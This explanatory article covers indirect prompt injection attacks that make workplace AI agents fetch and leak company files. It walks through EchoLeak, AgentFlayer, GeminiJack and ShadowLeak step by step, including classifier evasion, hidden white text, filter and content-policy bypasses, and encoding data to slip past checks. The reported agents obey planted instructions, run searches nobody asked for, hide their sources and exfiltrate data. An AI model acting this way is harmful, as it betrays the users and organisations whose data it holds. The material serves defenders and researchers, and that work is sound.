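# Attacks that use an emailed document to make an AI agent retrieve and leak company files

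## How can a document make an AI agent fetch company files?

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content that a large language model will read, such as an email, a web page or an attached document, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. If the software built around the model can also open the user's files and send messages, the planted instructions can make it search for confidential material and send it to the attacker, who never has to log in to anything.

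The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026). In those early attacks, the user was the attacker and tried to talk a chatbot out of its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. They anticipated attacks in which a personal assistant would read instructions in an email, open private data and send mail as instructed. Such software is now common in offices, and People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* cites Microsoft data that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents.

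### How an agent works

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names an outside function and supplies its inputs. For example, a tool call might request a file search for "March purchase orders". Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result, which the model reads before producing another tool call or an answer. These tools can reach other services through connectors, which are links that let an assistant (the product the user sees) read or act in a service such as Google Drive or SharePoint.

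A model's context window is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. According to *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), the controlling software typically assembles this text from the user's prompts, the earlier conversation, previous tool calls and their results. Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches for passages related to the question and adds them to the context window before the model answers. These passages may come from documents the user has never opened.

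The agent does all this with the user's permissions. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant can reach only data that the user is already allowed to view, but People Matters points out that old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups can give users access to far more than anyone intended. An employee might have had access to a restructuring plan for years without knowing it existed, and a search tool can find it in seconds.

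### Why the model has no dependable boundary between instructions and data

A person can tell an invoice from a manager's request, but a model receives both in its context window as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers use role tags to label which parts come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to obey the user and treat tool output as information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

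In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell investigated why prompt injection works. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model is assigning to a piece of text. The training data was identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. If the labels determined the role, the probes' "user" score should have dropped to nearly zero. Across four models it stayed between 76% and 88%, which indicates that the models still treated text that sounded like a user's as coming from the user.

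The same measure predicted whether an attack would work. Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to upload a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the surrounding text across 1,000 attempts. The agent complied 2% of the time when the command scored as least user-like and 70% of the time when it scored as most user-like. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may differ for the largest commercial systems.

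Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before adding the visitor's input, so the database can never read the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not work for prompt injection because natural language lacks a grammar like SQL's that distinguishes code from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison has become dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'", and that the flaw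 may never be fully mitigated.

There is now a proof of a limited version of this. Pant, Lohani and Kumar, in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate that the observer can reach is

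½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical, so at a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs once in a hundred guesses. At the model's input some overlap is certain, since a word like "should" gets the same vector in a manager's request and in a stranger's invoice. Deeper in the network, where the vectors have absorbed their context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it. Their theorem rules out a perfect guarantee from the model alone. It does not set a minimum failure rate, and it exempts designs in which something outside the model decides which tool calls may run.

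Training makes failures rarer. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the data-stealing attempts the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But in a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### The invoice

Suppose an accounts clerk has an assistant that can read her mail, search the company's cloud files and send messages. She receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier, with a plausible invoice attached. Below the figures are instructions for any software that processes the document, written in white text on a white page so that she doesn't see them. The instructions are to find the company's contracts and bank details and send them to an outside address. Later that morning, she tells the assistant to read the new invoices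 and match them to purchase orders.

For the theft to work, five links have to hold: delivery, reading, obeying, searching storage and sending the data out.

**Delivery** is the easy part. The attacker needs the clerk's email address and a message that gets past the spam and malware filters. The invoice contains only text, so a scanner has no malicious program to find. Greshake and colleagues class email as an "active" method because the attacker sends the text to the victim and doesn't have to wait for a search engine to turn it up.

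**Reading** means getting the text into the context window, and the text has no effect until then. Here the clerk's own request brings the invoice in. RAG might still have fetched it if she had asked about something else, so the attacker needs a document that looks relevant to a question she is likely to ask. The text may also have to pass an injection classifier, a filter designed to detect planted instructions before they reach the model. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim doesn't have to do anything with the attacker's message, not even open the email, though she may still have to use her assistant in the normal way.

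**Obeying** depends on luck and on how well the attacker words the planted request, which has to pass for part of the job. OpenAI has published an example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, of an email about "restructuring materials" that listed routine office chores. One chore was to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an external "compliance" system, which the email said the assistant had full authority to do. The attack worked in 50% of tests, but the test conditions favored the attacker because the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails and anything in them about a new employee process. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against very broad requests, such as telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed, because they make it easier for hidden instructions to mislead the agent. Our clerk's request is narrower,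 but matching invoices to purchase orders involves searching the files, so one more search would not look out of place.

**Searching storage** requires a connector to the files and a clerk with access to something worth stealing. The attacker does not need to know file names or how the folders are organised, because the model can turn a general description into search terms. The file store receives a request from the clerk's account for documents that the clerk may open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that flaws Microsoft patched between September and November 2026 let an attacker reach whatever the victim's permissions allowed, without taking over the victim's account.

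**Sending the data out** requires an outbound path, which is any route by which data can leave. The clerk's agent can send messages, so the obvious path is an email to the attacker. But this path is also the most likely to be checked, since developers often make an agent ask the user before it sends mail. An attacker can try to avoid that check by using an image instead.

### How a picture can carry data, and what a browser can do about it

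A web address names a server and a location on that server. It can also end in parameters, which are labels and values placed after a question mark. Mozilla's *What is a URL?* describes parameters as extra information for the server, whose owner decides how to use it. Browsers also load images by address, so when an assistant's answer includes an image, the browser showing that answer contacts the image's server without waiting for the user to click.

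Suppose the planted text gets the model to include an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the company's bank details as a parameter. When the browser requests the image, it sends those details to the server. The attacker can then read them in the server's request log, even if no image exists. EchoLeak, the first well-known zero-click case, could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through an image address, as Willison explained in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). He had already seen similar thefts demonstrated in a dozen other products.

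The usual defense is a content security policy (CSP), a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other content. The website supplies the list, and the browser enforces it. If an image's address does not match the list, the browser blocks the request before any data leaves.

How much this helps depends on how carefully the developer writes the list. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, warns that a policy is only as effective against data theft as its loosest entry. If a page forbids everything by default but accepts images from anywhere, data can still leak through images. Blocking images, scripts and fonts without setting a default leaves other kinds of request open, such as those a browser makes to load a page in advance. The W3C describes such policies as an extra layer of defence, not the first. A policy also covers only what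 the browser does on behalf of the page, so it does not apply if the assistant's own servers fetch the picture or the agent sends an email.

### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

According to Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), an agent is vulnerable to this kind of attack if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The clerk's agent has all three. Access to her mailbox alone would be enough, since it holds private correspondence, accepts text from strangers and sends messages. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that could read public reports anyone may file, open private code and publish the result.

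The test is useful because nobody has to predict the attacker's wording. Removing any one of the capabilities prevents the theft, even if the model obeys every planted instruction. Willison observes that vendors have almost always fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's means of sending data out. The test is about theft and does not cover every harm. For example, planted text could make an agent change a supplier's account number in the payment system without sending any data out.

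In computer security, a program in the clerk's situation is called a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file even though the user didn't, so the billing records were lost.

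Hardy traced the fault to a program that held authority from two sources and could not separate them. The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and the operating system checked the licence and found it valid. The clerk's agent is in much the same position. It can open the company's files, and a supplier who cannot open them can suggest which ones it should fetch.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if they had one. This works because the compiler receives the user's choice of file separately from its own instructions. A language model receives everything in one stream, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting what it can do.

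He likes a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice attack, because the agent would lose its file search as soon as it opened the supplier's document. But the agent would also be unable to look up the purchase order, as the clerk had asked.

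## How did one email get company data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot?

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found that an attacker could use a single email to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. They named the attack EchoLeak. It became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software flaws. The main source is *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* by Itay Ravia of Aim Labs (2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study that used public material and did not reproduce the attack, so its technical facts also come from Aim Labs.

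Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, as well as OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, so an outsider who cannot question a company's Copilot can still give it text to read by sending an email. In EchoLeak, the attacker emails an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's search returns part of that email along with genuine company documents, even if the employee never opened the email. The model follows the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into the address of an image. The employee's browser then tries to load the image, which sends the data on its way to the attacker.

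### Why the classifier let the email through

Microsoft used a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model. It calls this an XPIA classifier, after "cross-prompt injection attack", its term for indirect prompt injection. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the person receiving the email and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Colleagues and suppliers routinely email each other instructions, so little distinguished this message from legitimate ones.

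Aim Labs blames a shortage of training data. Planted instructions can be on any topic and in any tone or language, and there are few good collections of real examples. The disguise may also have helped at the next stage, since the agent that Ye and colleagues tested obeyed commands more often when they resembled a user's.

### Why ordinary questions brought the email in

A mailbox is too large to fit in a context window, so Copilot has to search it. Microsoft's *Semantic indexing for Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes combining keyword matching with search by meaning. Search by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get nearby points, so a question about "holiday" can find a document that only mentions "annual leave".

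The software turns the employee's question into a vector too and looks for the nearest texts. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the document's. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system keeps the few highest-scoring texts, perhaps five. Such systems usually cut long documents into chunks and give each chunk its own vector.

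A short email on one subject is unlikely to be useful to an attacker, because Copilot will retrieve it only for questions close to that subject. Aim Labs considered sending many emails but settled on one long email that the software would split into parts. Each part was presented as a complete guide to a different office topic, such as onboarding, leave of absence or common HR questions, and each contained the same instructions. The researchers call this "RAG spraying".

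The researchers had first considered a more technical method. In a trial with an OpenAI embedding model, they found that swapping and adding characters could lower a text's similarity to its original to 0.7, less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". They expected a language model to understand the altered text anyway, so an attacker could spread variants of one message across the embedding space. But unlike the topic headings, this method required knowing which embedding model Copilot used. They didn't know, so they couldn't work out where the variants would land.

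A calculation with invented numbers shows why spreading helps. Suppose the email splits into 40 chunks and a given question has a 2% chance of retrieving each one. Suppose also that these chances are independent, which is an assumption. The probability of retrieving at least one chunk is then

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%, compared with 2% for a single chunk.

Real chunks would not be independent. If all 40 were identical, they would match the same questions, so the chance would stay at 2%. If their topics were so distinct that no question could match two of them, the chance would be 40 × 2%, or 80%. An attacker therefore gains from varying the chunks. Aim Labs reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no rate.

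### What the attacker could take

The planted instructions were to take the most sensitive secret or personal information from the document, the context or earlier messages. All of that was already in the model's input. According to Aim Labs, it could include the whole conversation, any files and messages Copilot had fetched for the employee, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

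In Aim Labs' own account, Copilot fetched files because the employee had asked a question, and the attacker got some of the results. The planted text did not direct a separate search of the company's files, though several accounts suggest that it did. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot scanning emails in the background and then "digging into internal files". Reddy and Gujral write that the email could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files.

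This made the theft depend partly on luck. If an employee asked only about parental leave, the context might contain a leave policy but nothing worth stealing. The attacker could improve the odds by presenting a chunk as a guide to salary reviews, which Copilot would tend to retrieve alongside real documents about salaries. The attack could also expose earlier messages in the chat, including a confidential question asked ten minutes before. Unless somebody deleted the email, Copilot could retrieve it again with each new question.

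### How the data got out

Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attacker had to use the answer shown on the employee's screen. Microsoft had tried to prevent this with a filter that removed links to outside websites from answers before displaying them. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one. When the model used a less common form, the link stayed in.

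At this point the employee would still have had to click a link. But Markdown images could be written in the same alternative form, which the filter also missed, and browsers load images without a click.

The next obstacle was the page's content security policy, which stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server. But the policy permitted a long list of other sites, including much of Microsoft's own network. Aim Labs searched the list for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers found one in SharePoint, but using it would have required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that required no action from the victim.

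The image's address now pointed to the Teams service. One of its parameters was the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. The browser allowed the request because the Teams address was on its list of allowed addresses. A Microsoft server then passed the data to the attacker. The policy worked as designed, since the browser itself had contacted only Microsoft.

The last safeguard was that Copilot usually shows which documents it has used. The email included a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and the model did not mention it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

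*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025), published a month after the disclosure, divides the company's defences into two kinds. Probabilistic defences, such as the classifier, make an attack less likely to work. Deterministic defences can guarantee that a particular attack fails, and Microsoft prefers them where it can use them. The link filter and the security policy are both deterministic, but EchoLeak got past them because the filter missed one link notation and the policy allowed a service that would contact any server. A deterministic defence guarantees protection only in the cases its designers anticipated. Engineers can close a gap like the missing notation by adding it to the filter, but they can't fix a classifier as completely because it has to judge ordinary English.

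Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, though they accept that Copilot would then miss some relevant information. As far as Aim Labs knows, administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk.

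### How severe it was, and when Microsoft fixed it

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both scores with their components. Both organizations judged that an attacker could work over the internet, without an account or any action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity and judged that the damage could extend beyond the flawed component. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also explains that the lower score is a separate assessment. Microsoft has not withdrawn its higher score.

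Sources differ on the date of the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* and Reddy and Gujral both put it in May 2025. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that the work took about five months, which would mean June if counted from the January report. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, that further problems emerged in May, and that Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing. Microsoft's statement to Goldman confirms only that the fix was in place by 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

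Gruss thought five months was "on the (very) high side". He attributed some of the delay to the problem being new, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

No customers are known to have been affected, according to Microsoft and Aim Labs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June, according to GCVE.

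### How reliably can an attacker get a text retrieved?

Researchers testing prompt injection have often skipped the retrieval step. They might put the malicious text in the latest email and then have the user ask about that email. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether a search would find planted text without that help. They used 11 public collections built to evaluate search engines, on subjects from finance to medicine, each with 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one malicious document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

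Plain malicious instructions were never retrieved, because they were unrelated to the question and were competing with documents that were relevant to it. EchoLeak's chunks at least had relevant headings. Copying the question into the malicious text raised the retrieval rate, but only to about 20% on the hardest collection.

Chang and colleagues then added a short "trigger fragment", a string of words and word pieces chosen only to bring the text closer to the question. A program generates thousands of candidates, measures how close each one brings the malicious item to the question, keeps the best fifth, and generates more like them. The attacker needs to be able to send text to the embedding model and get vectors back, but doesn't need to see the model's inner workings or the company's documents. With OpenAI's model, this cost $0.21 per question.

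On most of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval. The two most resistant collections took about 15 tokens, which typically gave a retrieval rate above 80%. The number of documents made no visible difference, but how closely the genuine documents matched the question did. In one collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best genuine result's similarity to the question averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A company with many good documents on a subject is therefore harder to attack on that subject than one with few.

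The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask. Rewording the question usually lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points, and optimising the trigger for several wordings at once recovered the loss. A wrong guess about the embedding model can matter more. A trigger built with a small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, although triggers built with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

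These results also cover only search by embedding. Copilot adds keyword matching, so the results don't measure the success rate against Copilot. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such hybrid systems, or reranking, in which another model re-sorts the results before the main model sees them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) filled part of that gap with an attack designed to survive both chunking and reranking. It succeeded more than 88% of the time on each of three datasets.

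An agent that retrieves a malicious email doesn't always follow its instructions. Chang and colleagues gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o a real mailbox from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public. They planted one email for each of ten likely questions, with instructions to run a program that would steal the user's login keys. The optimised emails reached the context every time, but a single agent ran the program in only 2–4% of trials. When several agents shared the work, the program ran in 72% or 80% of trials, depending on the version of the attack. The researchers suspect that the agent running the code saw only a request from another agent it trusted, not the email behind it. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this explanation doesn't depend on its age.

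Defenders can also act at the retrieval stage. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each search result for relevance, signs of search manipulation and resemblance to an instruction. It withholds any result that scores too high and moves the next one up. In tests with 300 questions and four styles of planted page, the share of those pages reaching the top ten fell from 85–94% to 14–16%, with almost no effect on the ranking of clean documents. Under one of the search methods, about half of the planted requests worded as questions or as conversation still got through, a weakness familiar from EchoLeak. The researchers fixed their pages in advance, so the results don't show how the screen would perform against someone trying to beat it.

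### Does "scope violation" add anything to "indirect prompt injection"?

Aim Labs classes EchoLeak as an indirect prompt injection but considers that term too broad, and proposes "LLM scope violation" for this type of attack. In a scope violation, an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model "attend to trusted data in the model's context without the user's explicit consent". On this view, an email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use the company's internal data.

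Copilot was authorised to read the data because the employee was, but the sender of the email was not. The word "scope" is therefore easy to misread, since Goldman explains the term as a model being tricked into using data beyond what it is authorised to handle.

Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, because models have never been able to take into account where their tokens came from. He has a good case that it isn't new, since Aim Labs' own comparison with traditional security amounts to Hardy's confused deputy.

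"Scope violation" is a narrower term than "indirect prompt injection". If a supplier hides a line in an email telling any assistant that summarises it to call the supplier reliable, that is an indirect prompt injection, but it isn't a scope violation because it uses no data from inside the company. An instruction to change the supplier's account number isn't a scope violation either, if the agent can make the change without consulting anything confidential. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend.

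A scope violation can also occur without data leaving the company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* attributes the fault to a combination much like Willison's lethal trifecta, and closing the Teams route would break that combination. The violation would remain under Aim Labs' definition, because a stranger's email would still determine what the model did with the company's data.

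Aim Labs argues that a specific name for the flaw would help engineers defend against it. "Buffer overflow" covers a large family of programming errors, and singling out the "stack overflow" helped engineers develop a specific protection against it. The equivalent here would be a check on whose text is causing the assistant to use whose data, which would not depend on recognising suspicious wording. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) treats a similar case, in which an outsider's email influences what an assistant retrieves from a mailbox, as an access control problem, without using the new term. If Willison is right that the model loses track of where text came from, other software has to do the checking.

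Such a check would also need a rule for what counts as consent. The clerk who asks her assistant to match invoices to purchase orders wants it to use a supplier's document to look up company records. She has agreed to that lookup, but probably not to one for the prices of the supplier's competitors, even if the invoice contains instructions for both. Aim Labs' definition requires the user's "explicit consent" but doesn't specify how much a request like hers covers.

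## What changes when the agent can search cloud storage itself?

In EchoLeak, the attacker could take only what Copilot had already fetched for the employee. If the planted text can also make the agent run a search, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the employee to ask about something valuable.

Suppose the accounts clerk asks her assistant to summarise an invoice that contains hidden instructions to find payroll records. The model may respond by calling the file search tool with the query "payroll". The attacker would then have chosen both the tool and the query, even though the clerk only asked for a summary.

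When the search is directed like this, the attack works with any question that brings the planted text into the context window. The attacker can also ask for several searches, or for a search that builds on the results of an earlier one.

The drawback for the attacker is that the model must make at least one tool call that the user never asked for, and it may refuse or get the call wrong. Researchers disclosed three such attacks in 2025, two on ChatGPT and one on Google's assistant for companies. In both ChatGPT cases, their first attempts failed.

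### From a summary to a search for API keys

Zenity Labs (2025), the research team of the security company Zenity, gave the name AgentFlayer to a set of attacks on workplace AI products. Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented them in August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The best-known one used ChatGPT's connectors, then a new feature, to reach a victim's Google Drive. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes this attack step by step.

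The attacker prepares an ordinary-looking document and adds tiny white text that a person would not notice. The victim uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. The hidden text begins by imitating the end of the document, so that the rest seems to come from the user. It then cancels the request for a summary and presents a story about a developer on a deadline who needs API keys, the strings that programs use to log in to other services. In the story, the keys are somewhere in the user's Drive and ChatGPT has to find them.

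The instructions name the tool ChatGPT should use for the search and tell it not to look in the uploaded document or mention what it is doing. They then tell it to write the keys into the URL of an image.

The researchers' first attempt leaked no data because an OpenAI check called url_safe blocked the image. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT app sent the image's address to an OpenAI service and loaded the image only if the service classified the address as safe. The check rejected the researchers' address, which belonged to a public service for testing software. OpenAI had introduced url_safe in December 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind that blog, had told the company about data leaks through images early in 2023.

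Zenity's researchers then moved their image to Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft file-hosting service whose addresses the check accepted. Anyone can rent space there and log every request for their files, including its parameters. This time, when the victim asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the Drive, found the keys and displayed the image, and the keys appeared in the attacker's log.

EchoLeak also sent its data through a Microsoft address, but a Teams service forwarded the request to the attacker's server. In AgentFlayer, the attacker was a customer of the trusted host and could read the log directly, so nothing had to forward the data. Checking a host's reputation can't prevent this if the host rents space to the public. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger describes using the same hosting service in another attack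 on ChatGPT. He was surprised that OpenAI had still not fixed some of the url_safe gaps he had reported in October 2024.

The attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents, according to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*. This limit matters little for API keys, because a key is short and may give access to a service that holds far more data than would fit in an image address.

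The Decoder also reports that OpenAI quickly patched the attack shown at Black Hat. Rehberger dates a stronger version of url_safe to around August 2025, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the newer rule. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses without access to users' conversations. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, it tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. An address that ChatGPT has just built from someone's private keys should not be in the crawler's index, even if the host is reputable. Some leaks remain possible, and Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack that bypassed a related ban on altering addresses.

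### Was it zero-click?

In Zenity Labs' walkthrough, the victim has to upload the document but doesn't have to click on anything afterward. Zenity calls this a "0-click" attack, although the upload means it is not zero-click in the usual sense.

Zenity's view has some merit. Opening an unknown program is a well-known risk, but asking an assistant to summarise a document looks harmless. A careful employee might do it to avoid opening a strange file themselves. In the demonstration, the victim also saw no suspicious link and was not asked to approve anything.

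The Decoder describes a version that fits the term better. The attacker only has to share the document with the victim, which puts it in the victim's Drive. An ordinary request, such as summarising a recent meeting, could then trigger the hidden text. This may be what Zenity Labs means when it claims that an attacker could hijack ChatGPT sessions "using just an email address", since an email address is enough to share a file on Google Drive. The Decoder's other article on the research, *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, uses both labels for the set of attacks.

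The shared version is harder in one respect, because a search has to return the document before the model can read it, whereas an uploaded document is certain to reach the model. Chang and colleagues studied this retrieval problem.

Staff who avoid uploading files from strangers are safer from attacks that rely on an upload, but this habit does nothing against a file that the assistant finds by itself. It is also little help against a malicious colleague. Zenity points out that an insider could add hidden text to every document they can edit, or send colleagues long, trustworthy-looking files that the recipients would probably want summarised.

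### When an employee's search starts the attacker's search

GeminiJack got in the same way as EchoLeak, but it also directed the AI's search. Noma Security, which published the attack on 8 December 2025, found that attackers could use planted text to take over searches in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies. Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product for building search tools, had the same weakness.

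The attacker could put instructions for the model in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared Google Doc. In Noma's example, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, an outsider shares a document about budgets without triggering a notification. Later, an employee asks Gemini Enterprise for the company's budgets. The search retrieves the real budget documents along with the attacker's, which contains instructions to search again for documents with words such as "confidential", "salary" or "API key".

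The model followed both sets of instructions, according to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. It answered the employee's question and also put the results of the attacker's search into an image address. The browser then sent those results to the attacker's server. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* quotes Noma as writing that "no clicks were required from the targeted employee". The claim is accurate here because the employee only had to run a normal search, not open the document.

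Getting the data out was simpler than in EchoLeak or AgentFlayer because the attacker didn't need a trusted host. Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, says in TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* that Google did not filter the HTML in the assistant's answers, so an image could point directly to the attacker's server. Noma did not measure how much data an image address could carry, but its researchers extracted lengthy emails, so the small capacity that The Decoder reported for AgentFlayer does not apply to all theft through images.

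A shared document could also affect more than one person. Noma's example works on any employee who asks about budgets, and Brodt and colleagues note that a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. By contrast, in AgentFlayer's upload version, the attacker had to get each victim to upload the file.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that it had dealt with the flaw and that Noma's description was accurate. SecurityWeek and TechNadu date Noma's report of the flaw to May 2025, while SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* date it to June. SC Media reports that Google and Noma had resolved the flaw by November.

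Google's changes are less clear. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise and altered how both products work with their retrieval and indexing systems. Noma's blog post says the fix addressed the confusion between instructions and content. But Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, and that Noma didn't know whether Google had cleaned the content, changed the parsing rules or restructured retrieval. No one has found a way to make a model reliably separate instructions from content, so Google probably didn't remove the confusion itself, but it may have made this route unusable.

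### Sending the data from OpenAI's own servers

In EchoLeak, AgentFlayer and GeminiJack, the victim's browser sent the data when it loaded an image. ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, did not use the browser. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and connected accounts before it writes a report. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers and can open web pages from there.

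Radware's *ShadowLeak* assumes the user has connected Gmail to the agent and allowed web search. The attacker sends an email with instructions that may be invisible to a human reader. The instructions tell the agent to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox, then include them in the URL of a page that is supposedly an employee lookup service but belongs to the attacker. When the user asks the agent to research the day's emails, it reads the attacker's message along with the rest and opens that URL, without the user seeing an image or an approval box.

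The planted text had less influence over the search here than in the other two attacks. The user had asked the agent to read everything about a new employee, so it would have opened the email with the name and address anyway. The attacker mainly controlled the second tool, which opened the web page.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the agent to use that tool. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, even when they presented the request as the user's own wish. With other versions, it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then learned the name of the browsing tool by asking the agent what tools it had and reading the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, and they told the agent to use that tool.

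That worked some of the time, but many requests still failed, so the researchers told the agent to keep trying, claiming that the connection was poor. The agent then sometimes opened the page but left out the personal data. Finally, the researchers told it to encode the data first, supposedly to protect it. According to Radware, the model encoded the data before calling the tool, so any check at the tool received only a harmless-looking string of characters.

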